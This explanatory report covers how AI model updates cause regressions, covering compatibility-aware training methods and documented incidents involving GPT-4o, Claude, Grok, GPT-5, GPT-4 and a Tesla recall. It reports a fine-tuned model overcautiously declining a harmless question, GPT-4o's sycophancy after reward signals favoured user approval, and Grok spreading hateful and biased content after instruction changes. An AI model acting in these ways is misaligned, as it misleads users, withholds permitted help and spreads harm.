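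If 60 per cent of the old model's correct answers became wrong, the new model could be right more often overall only if the old one had been right in less than 62.5 per cent of cases. A model's discrimination score can improve without it getting more answers right, because the score measures how well it ranks cases, while the number of right answers also depends on the cut-off between a yes and a no. Part of the incompatibility may therefore have come from a shift in scores around the cut-off, which a developer can sometimes correct without retraining the model.

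To make updates more compatible, the team changed the measure of error that training reduces, which is called the loss. The usual loss ignores the previous model. The team added a second term, called dissonance:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss on an example. D equals L if the old model got that example right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much extra weight new errors carry. If λ is 2, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on one it got wrong.

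Small values of λ made the simple statistical models more compatible and reduced their performance only slightly. Performance fell further as compatibility increased. The full version of the work, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), presents the method as a way for developers to choose a balance between compatibility and performance.

### Why retraining moves the errors

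Negative flips occur even when a developer changes almost nothing. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same design and data can end with different weights. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in this random start. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent without improving accuracy.

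Large improvements in accuracy reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a far more accurate network, the new network still made errors that AlexNet had not made on about 3 per cent of all images.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in language tasks. They trained BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. When they retrained it with a different random start, its average accuracy stayed at 86.03 per cent, but 4.17 per cent of its answers flipped from right to wrong. On a task about duplicate questions, moving to a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the net gain.

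Both teams tried two remedies. In *distillation*, the developer trains the new model to match both the right answers and another model's outputs. Yan and colleagues had the new model match the old one on every example, but gave six times as much weight to examples the old model had got right. An *ensemble* combines the answers of several separately trained models, so that their random differences partly cancel out.

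The table shows negative flips as a percentage of all cases. The language figures are averages over seven tasks.

| Update | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, same network retrained (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44 | 2.35 | 1.70 |
| Images, larger network (Yan and colleagues) | 4.89 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| Language, same model retrained (Xie and colleagues) | 4.31 | 2.99 | 1.90 |
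| Language, larger model (Xie and colleagues) | 4.57 | 2.91 | 3.63 |

Ensembles usually did best, but they take more computation to run. The image ensembles contained 16 networks each, so every prediction took about 16 times as much. Xie and colleagues suggest that ensembles mainly remove random variation, which would explain why distillation worked better when the new language model was a different size.

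The extra penalty proposed by Bansal and colleagues did not carry over well to image networks. When Yan and colleagues tried the same weighting, flips fell only from 6.44 to 5.72 per cent on one collection of images and rose from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent on a second. They explain that it was hard to find a weight strong enough to matter that did not make the network memorise its training examples.

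### Updates to large language models

A company that builds on a large language model often trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the company has to retrain its adapters. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the model caused negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even when they trained the new adapter exactly as they had trained the old one.

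Moving from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding (72.74 to 72.91 per cent), but 10.27 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong. To reduce these flips, researchers gave the new model's adapter, a small set of added weights, another round of training. They kept it close to the ordinary new version where it predicted the right next piece of text, and pulled it towards the old version where it was wrong. Flips from right to wrong fell to 6.10 per cent of answers, about 40 per cent lower than before.

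That was the best result. The method did little when the two versions differed greatly in ability, and in one update between Microsoft's Phi models it slightly increased the number of flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that developers should count cases where the old and new versions of a model are both wrong, but in different ways. Someone who knows that a tool always confuses two suppliers can correct for it, but that correction no longer works if an update makes the tool confuse two others instead. The argument is plausible, but they measured models' answers, not users' reactions to them.

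### Can anyone predict which answers will flip?

If a developer knew which answers were likely to have flipped, it could send only those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 on six updates to openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved math problems and wrote code. In one negative flip, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new version chose the howler monkey.

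For the five updates between closely related models, negative flips affected between 2.6 and 55.2 per cent of the old version's correct answers, depending on the update and the test. Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs. Some, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, can be measured using only one version. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probable the new answer is under the new model than under the old one.

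The best sign depended on the task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between versions helped more often on code and harder mathematics. Answers that the old model had been unsure of were more likely to flip on multiple-choice questions, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weakest in code. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one alone.

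Even the best signs of a flip were weaker when measured over all questions. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence distinguished flips from other answers with a discrimination score of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, among questions the old model had got right. But a developer doesn't usually know whether the old model would have got a user's new question right, and over all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

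Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's improvements, because the old model gets those questions wrong. Only one of the three updates they tried showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. That gain came from a small coding test with only 17 negative flips, five of which the method caught, and they had chosen the warning sign after seeing the results.

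The study does not show how well such signs would work on the largest commercial models. Many of the signs depend on a model's internal workings, which companies that sell access over the internet don't reveal. A hospital or insurer that buys this access could not calculate those signs.

Each model also answered each question only once, with random variation turned off. Commercial chatbots usually have it on, so a user who gets a worse answer after an update may have got it by chance, and the old version could have given the same answer. Sheng and Lu cite Cacioli (2026), who proposes asking each version the same question many times to separate real changes from chance.

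### Other software can depend on old errors

An update can cause harm even when users' habits play no part. Suppose the emergency department's old tool overstated every patient's risk by 10 points. The hospital's engineers noticed, and wrote a program that subtracts 10 from each score and alerts a nurse if the result is 60 or more. The developer then makes the model more accurate by fixing the fault, but the hospital's program still subtracts 10. A patient whose true risk is 65 now gets a score of 55, so the program doesn't alert a nurse.

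Yan and colleagues describe how changing a classifier can break the larger system it belongs to. In photo search, for example, a model may turn each picture into a list of numbers, which other software compares to find similar pictures. A new model's lists may be better on their own but useless for comparison with the old model's. In 2020 Yan and colleagues said such breakages were why companies seldom updated their models. Developers of leading language models now update them frequently, as Sheng and Lu note, so the surrounding software has to handle changes much more often.

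### Retraining on data that the old model influenced

A model can also change the records that its developer later uses to retrain it. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same symptoms, and 40 of them would collapse without early treatment. The model flags all 100, staff treat them early, and only 10 collapse. If the developer trains the next version on these records but leaves out who was treated early, the new version will estimate the risk at 10 per cent. If the hospital's cut-off is 20 per cent, the new version will not flag patients with these symptoms, and without early treatment 40 in every 100 will collapse.

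Engineers call this a feedback loop. An ordinary test would not reveal it, because the examples held back for testing come from the same records. The new version would predict a 10 per cent risk, the records would show that 10 per cent had collapsed, and the model would look accurate.

Missing results can cause a similar problem. A bank that follows a model's advice and refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the model wrongly advises against lending to a group of people, the bank will collect little evidence of the mistake, and retraining may preserve it.

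A developer can reduce these errors by recording what people did in response to each score and including that in the training data. It can also learn from cases where nobody acted on the model's advice, which a bank can create by approving a few risky loans at random and accepting the losses. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients it believes are in danger, so it has to rely more on good records and on data from before it introduced the tool.

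### Fine-tuning that damages other abilities

Developers often fine-tune a language model, or train it further, to make its replies more like those people prefer. This changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so improving it in one area can make it worse in others.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It solved 39.87 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning on people's preferences, but only 5.45 per cent after fine-tuning with a common method called direct preference optimisation. Its score on a truthfulness test rose from 47 to 64 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the improved areas could have missed the damage. Fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious. One fine-tuned model did not directly answer "What are the toughest questions in the world?", a harmless question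 that the earlier version had answered well.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called FlipGuard, which looks for training examples where fine-tuning has made the preferred reply less probable than before, and adds a penalty that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour on those examples. FlipGuard raised the mathematics score to 24.72 per cent, but a penalty applied to every example raised it to 24.03, so singling out the damaged examples contributed little there. With another fine-tuning method, based on reinforcement learning, the score had fallen only to 34.57 per cent. FlipGuard restored it to 39.04, while the general penalty did not help.

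Flips are harder to count when a question has no single right answer. Zhu and colleagues used other models to judge whether each reply was worse than the one the model gave before fine-tuning. Three judges rated 56, 40 and 24 per cent of the same replies as worse. A reported flip rate for open-ended replies may therefore depend as much on the choice of judge as on the update.

### What compatibility costs

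A low flip rate is no achievement by itself, because a developer can avoid every negative flip by keeping the old model. Yan and colleagues found that reducing flips often raised the new model's error rate only slightly. When they replaced a classifier with a larger one, distillation cut flips from 4.89 to 2.92 per cent and raised the error rate from 25.85 to 26.53 per cent. In another test, where both the network and the training data grew, distillation avoided about one negative flip per 100 images but added nearly five errors per 100 overall.

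Distillation does not always reduce accuracy. It raised the average accuracy of the larger language model that Xie and colleagues tested, and MUSCLE raised Llama 2's score on the language understanding test by more than six points. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the new adapter may combine what both versions know. The extra round of training may also have helped.

However, imitation helps only if the old model is good enough. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved only 3.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, and making its successor imitate it lowered the successor's score by three points and prevented almost no flips. A new model can also inherit the old one's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that it might inherit biases too, though they did not test this. A developer could have the new model imitate only the old one's correct answers, but when Yan and colleagues tried this, it worked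 much less well than imitating all the answers.

The correct answer can also change. If a new drug changes how doctors treat some lung cancers, as happened with IBM's Watson project, a tool that keeps giving the old advice is wrong even though it is fully compatible with its predecessor. The developer has to update the correct answers before counting flips, or it will count outdated advice as correct.

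Compatibility also helps existing users more than future ones, who have no habits built around the old version, so the balance between compatibility and accuracy can change over time. In the invented emergency department, the old tool flagged 860 of every 1,000 adults who collapse and missed 140. If nurses watch for the kinds of patient it tends to miss and catch half of those 140, the department identifies 930. The developer could release a version that flags 890 but misses 40 whom the old one flagged, or a compatible version that flags only 870 but has no negative flips.

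| | Old version | More accurate version | Compatible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 860 | 890 | 870 |
| Caught by nurses at first | 70 | 35 | 65 |
| Total at first | 930 | 925 | 935 |
| Total once nurses know the new weak spots | 930 | 945 | 935 |

At first the more accurate version does worse than the tool it replaces, because nurses are not watching for the 40 patients it has started to miss. Once they learn to watch for those patients, it gives the best results. The better choice therefore depends on how quickly nurses can learn where the new version fails, and on whether the developer leaves it in place long enough for them to learn. If the developer replaces it every few weeks with another incompatible version, the department may never reach 945.

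## What went wrong in documented model and product updates?

Users of the leading chatbots now get a changed version every few weeks. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four changes to ChatGPT's quick "Instant" models between 22 January and 16 March 2026, all at least partly about tone or style. The top-performing model also changes often. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of model performance. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led this index for about a year, but after it lost the lead in February 2024, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

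When one of these updates goes wrong, outsiders learn the cause mostly from the company that made it. Users can confirm some of what the company reports, such as dates and symptoms, but they usually can't check its explanation.

### A more flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, says that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

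This update changed the model's weights. OpenAI trains such versions partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

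OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has become less accurate.

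The update did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed tasks before release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the result was weak evidence that the approval was deserved.

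OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

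By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early usage and user feedback. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. In the release notes, OpenAI had said only that the update made "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responded, including making it more proactive.

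OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. But a system that counts flagged content would not necessarily have detected flattery.

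### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

A model can give worse answers even if its developer doesn't change the weights. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report poor replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the hardware and software that run the models. Anthropic runs them on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind of chip needs its own adjustments.

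The earliest bug, which appeared on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

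About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small error rate can affect many users if they send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going to the wrong type, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once. The errors also clustered because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so one person could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none.

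Anthropic introduced another bug on 25 August, when it misconfigured the servers that use Google's chips. Claude writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on how probable each is. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply. It could also cause obvious errors in code that Claude wrote.

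The last bug had been hidden by a workaround for another problem. In December 2024, engineers found that the software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added the workaround. The token was dropped because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code to fix this properly and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and whether it did could depend on unrelated things, such as whether an engineer had switched on a debugging tool.

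Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they could not easily examine the bad replies.

Users noticed the decline first, but Anthropic initially found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. On 2 September they removed the fault that produced stray characters, eight days after it appeared. By 12 September they had rolled back the faulty token-selection code on the affected models. They began fixing the routing bug on 4 September, but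 the fix did not reach customers on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September, 44 days after the bug appeared.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. It also said it never reduces quality because of high demand. The bugs are enough to explain the reported symptoms, but outsiders cannot verify that statement about demand.

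### Overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again reported that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

The first was a deliberate change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better results, but some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the decision. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added reminders of this, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April because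 users said they preferred better answers.

On 26 March, Anthropic also changed how Claude Code handled old sessions. The program keeps a record of Claude's earlier reasoning so that the model can take into account why it made an edit. To save money, the program was supposed to clear the older reasoning once when someone returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug also forced the system to reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

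Several human and automated reviewers had approved the faulty code, and it had passed several kinds of test. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions where engineers might have seen it. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

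On 16 April, Anthropic released the model Opus 4.7. It tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop of that size on one unnamed test is modest evidence of how much worse the product became for users.

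The dates show why the causes were hard to separate.

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort | Weaker answers, unless the user raised the setting |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort; memory bug | Weaker answers, plus forgetfulness in sessions resumed after a break |
| 7–9 April | Memory bug | Forgetfulness in resumed sessions only |
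| 10–15 April | None of the three | Normal performance, with an updated program |
| 16–19 April | Length instruction | Somewhat worse programming |

Suppose an engineer had suspected the lower effort setting and looked at complaints after 7 April to see whether raising it again had helped. Complaints about forgetfulness would have continued, which could have suggested that the lower setting was not to blame. Users' reports would also have conflicted, since someone who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before 16 April.

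Anthropic says users who sent specific, repeatable examples made the diagnosis possible. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, test every system prompt change broadly on each model, and release more gradually any changes that might reduce quality. It also reset subscribers' usage limits.

Anthropic made these promises seven months after it had promised to check quality continuously on the systems that customers use. Users still found the new problems before the company's tests did. The company may still have kept its earlier promise. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect the service that gives other companies direct access to the models, so the earlier checks may have worked as intended on a part of the system that had no fault.

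OpenAI made a similar mistake on 10 January 2026. While shortening two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2, it accidentally shortened a third, "Extended", which users select when they want a more careful answer. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The release notes mention the January change only in the entry that announces the correction.

### Grok's changed instructions

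An instruction can also damage a product within hours. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies publicly to people on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the order only after it had reached the public and users had pointed it out. The company's chief engineer said that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad the prompts were open to users (Fortune, 2025).

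At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. The new version directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence. A baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics got an answer about South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The behaviour lasted a few hours. CNBC Africa reported that users spread the news by posting screenshots.

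xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got round the company's review process, so this was not a case of a test giving the wrong result. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to watch for such incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. VentureBeat noted that the statement was vague about who was responsible and exactly what had happened.

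Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company had updated separate software that supplied Grok's instructions. The update unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and be engaging, and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI said these instructions together led Grok to repeat and reinforce the hatred in users' posts.

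Tests of the update's intended effects could easily have missed the old lines, because nobody expected them to return. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and found the responsible lines by experimentally removing instructions. It disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It then deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

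Other evidence complicates this account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A critic quoted in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) blamed that change, but noted that Grok had already used an antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times. Musk offered two more explanations, saying on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' requests and complaining on 12 July of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025).

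These explanations could all be partly true. A model trained on hateful material may produce little of it until it is given both an instruction to be provocative and a hateful post. But the explanations call for different repairs. Deleting the old instructions would restore the earlier behaviour if they were the whole cause, but if the training data was also faulty, the model could fail again under some other instruction.

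Later problems give some support to that second possibility. In mid-July, xAI acknowledged two faults in the newly released Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and adopted the "MechaHitler" joke from its own bad publicity, and when asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company changed the prompts again. In March 2026, X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). That record shows that the 2025 repairs had not stopped offensive output, but it does not connect the posts with an update.

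### When users want the old model back

In the cases above, users got back what they had lost when a company restored a setting or removed a fault, but when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people objected to the replacement itself. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5. Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that ordinary users got no transition period. According to VentureBeat, business and education accounts kept the old models for 60 days.

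OpenAI wanted to spare people a confusing menu of models. Many had stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default and had never tried the stronger models. In the new system, software chose a suitable version of GPT-5 for each request. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, this software broke for several hours on launch day, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

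The loudest complaint was about the new model's manner. One user accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be better at complex reasoning and programming, but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role play and emotional nuance. The user found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Accuracy tests could not have revealed this problem, because even a version with no new errors, or negative flips, could still have disappointed someone who valued the old model's manner.

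Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as saying that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (2025) reports that he later admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch.

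Bringing GPT-4o back had a drawback. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had written that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, so it may have given poor advice to some of the people who missed it most. That could justify replacing the model, but it also made an abrupt withdrawal riskier, since people who depend on a chatbot for support may take its sudden loss badly.

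On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand, because people without a paid account had not been able to choose the model since August. Applied to the 700 million weekly users that Willison reported in 2025, it would be 700,000 people, though OpenAI's percentage is based on daily use.

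### Cars that braked for no reason

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update over the internet to cars in a limited trial of its "Full Self-Driving" system. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings, and some cars were braking hard when there was no emergency, which put them at risk of being hit from behind.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, traces the fault to communication between the car's two computer chips. One chip can go into a low-power sleep while the parked car monitors its surroundings or waits for its owner to summon it. With the new software, the chips could lose contact when the sleeping one woke up. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes wrongly calculated a negative speed for a nearby vehicle, which could trigger the warnings and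 the brakes.

The filing does not describe the tests Tesla ran before the release, so it does not show whether they should have found the fault. The fault required a particular sequence of events that only some drivers would have encountered. Tesla received 39 reports that might relate to the problem, about one for every 300 of the 11,728 cars involved, but not every driver who experienced a false alarm would have reported it.

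Within hours, Tesla stopped the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic braking, or did both. Disabling those functions stopped the false alarms but left drivers without their help in a real emergency until the fix arrived. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the original release. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

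When Tesla decided on a formal recall on Tuesday, most of the work of correcting the software was already under way over the internet. The company promised to notify owners by letter and to keep the correction in later versions. Every affected car had the correction by 12 November. The recall filing is Tesla's own account, but federal rules require a manufacturer to state the cause, the number of vehicles and a dated sequence of events, whereas the chatbot companies chose what to include in their explanations.

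### Which changes were careless?

The table puts the cases side by side. The times run from the release of a change to its reversal or repair.

| Case | What changed | Who raised the alarm | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Users and internal monitoring | About 5 days |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Software that runs the models | Users | 8 to 44 days |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default setting, session memory, instructions | Users | 4 to 34 days |
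| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | Users | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions, according to xAI | xAI, by its own account | 16 hours until shutdown |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Whole model, and the choice of models | Users | About 5 days, for paying users |
| Tesla, October 2021 | Car software | Drivers | About a day and a half |

Only the two GPT cases clearly involved different weights. In most of the others, the company changed the product layer. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell a customer that it hasn't retrained the model, even while the product is getting worse.

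The obvious failures ended soonest. When a car brakes on an empty road or a chatbot praises Hitler, there is little doubt that something is wrong. Claude's faults were intermittent and affected only some users, and because any language model makes occasional mistakes, a single bad answer did not prove there was a fault. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a subtle fault in a medical or legal tool could last for weeks, especially if its users cannot easily recognise a wrong answer.

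Carelessness is clearest in the Grok case of May 2025. xAI had learned in February that a bad instruction could reach the public, yet three months later a single person could still bypass its review. The July failure was harder to predict in detail, but it happened after the company had promised stricter control of its prompts. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was also avoidable. The company had promised in May to communicate better about updates, and a transition period would have required no new technology. Altman seems to have been surprised by how attached people were, but OpenAI had given business customers 60 days, so it evidently understood that some users needed time.

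The GPT-4o update that made the model flattering falls somewhere between a mistaken expectation and a careless update. The effect of combining several rewards is hard to predict, but sycophancy was a known risk, nobody had written a release test for it, and the testers' unease gave OpenAI a reason to wait. Anthropic's decision to lower the effort setting also turned out badly, though the company had measured the loss, explained the change and let users reverse it.

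Anthropic's token-selection bug was arguably the hardest to foresee, because engineers exposed it while fixing another fault and it could disappear when they looked for it. The memory bug in Claude Code also got through several layers of review. But an unforeseeable fault does not excuse a slow response. Anthropic could not reasonably have predicted every effect of its server change on 29 August, but the jump in complaints that day was a reason to check that change.

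These judgements depend on what each company disclosed. A company has an interest in describing a poor decision as a bug, and in explaining a fault only after fixing it. None of the accounts includes a negative flip rate or the number of people who acted on a bad answer, so readers cannot compare the harm across cases. Disclosure can also distort comparisons between companies, because a long postmortem gives critics details that a short notice leaves out. OpenAI explained its withdrawal of the o4-mini update in one sentence, which is not enough to tell how serious the fault was.

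## How can a harmful update be caught, and who must be told?

In most of the cases above, users noticed a bad update before the company did. But users also complain when nothing has changed. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 per cent of its answers right, and a million people each ask it 20 questions a week. On average, each person gets two wrong answers a week, but by chance about 43,000 people will get five or more, and many of them could reasonably conclude that the chatbot has got worse.

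The way people use a chatbot can also change. As they come to trust it, they may give it harder work or start to notice mistakes they used to miss. When users complained about GPT-4, Willison (2023) thought they were probably seeing more of its flaws because the novelty had worn off. He also said the lack of release notes might be the more important issue, because developers could not build dependable software on a model that changed in undocumented ways.

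### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

To find out whether a model has changed, someone has to ask both versions the same questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI still offered side by side. On one task, saying whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The researchers had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 supplied in March, but in June it mostly answered with only a yes or no.

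Those figures come from a revised test; the original used 500 numbers that were all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that testing only primes had made a change of guess look like a collapse in ability.

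Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes to their test, and GPT-4's score still fell. But these non-primes were easier to identify than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which had no factor below 30, so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of non-primes are divisible by 2 or 5. A model that called every number prime unless its last digit ruled that out would score about 84 per cent on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but the revised result does not rule out the critics' explanation.

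Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long, expensive first round of training. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can change which abilities the model shows in response to a given request.

In Chen and colleagues' programming tests, 52 per cent of GPT-4's programs passed in March exactly as the model wrote them, but only 10 per cent did in June, mainly because the model had started to put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed. The model had become better at programming, but a company whose software ran the replies directly would have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can affect users much as a loss of ability would.

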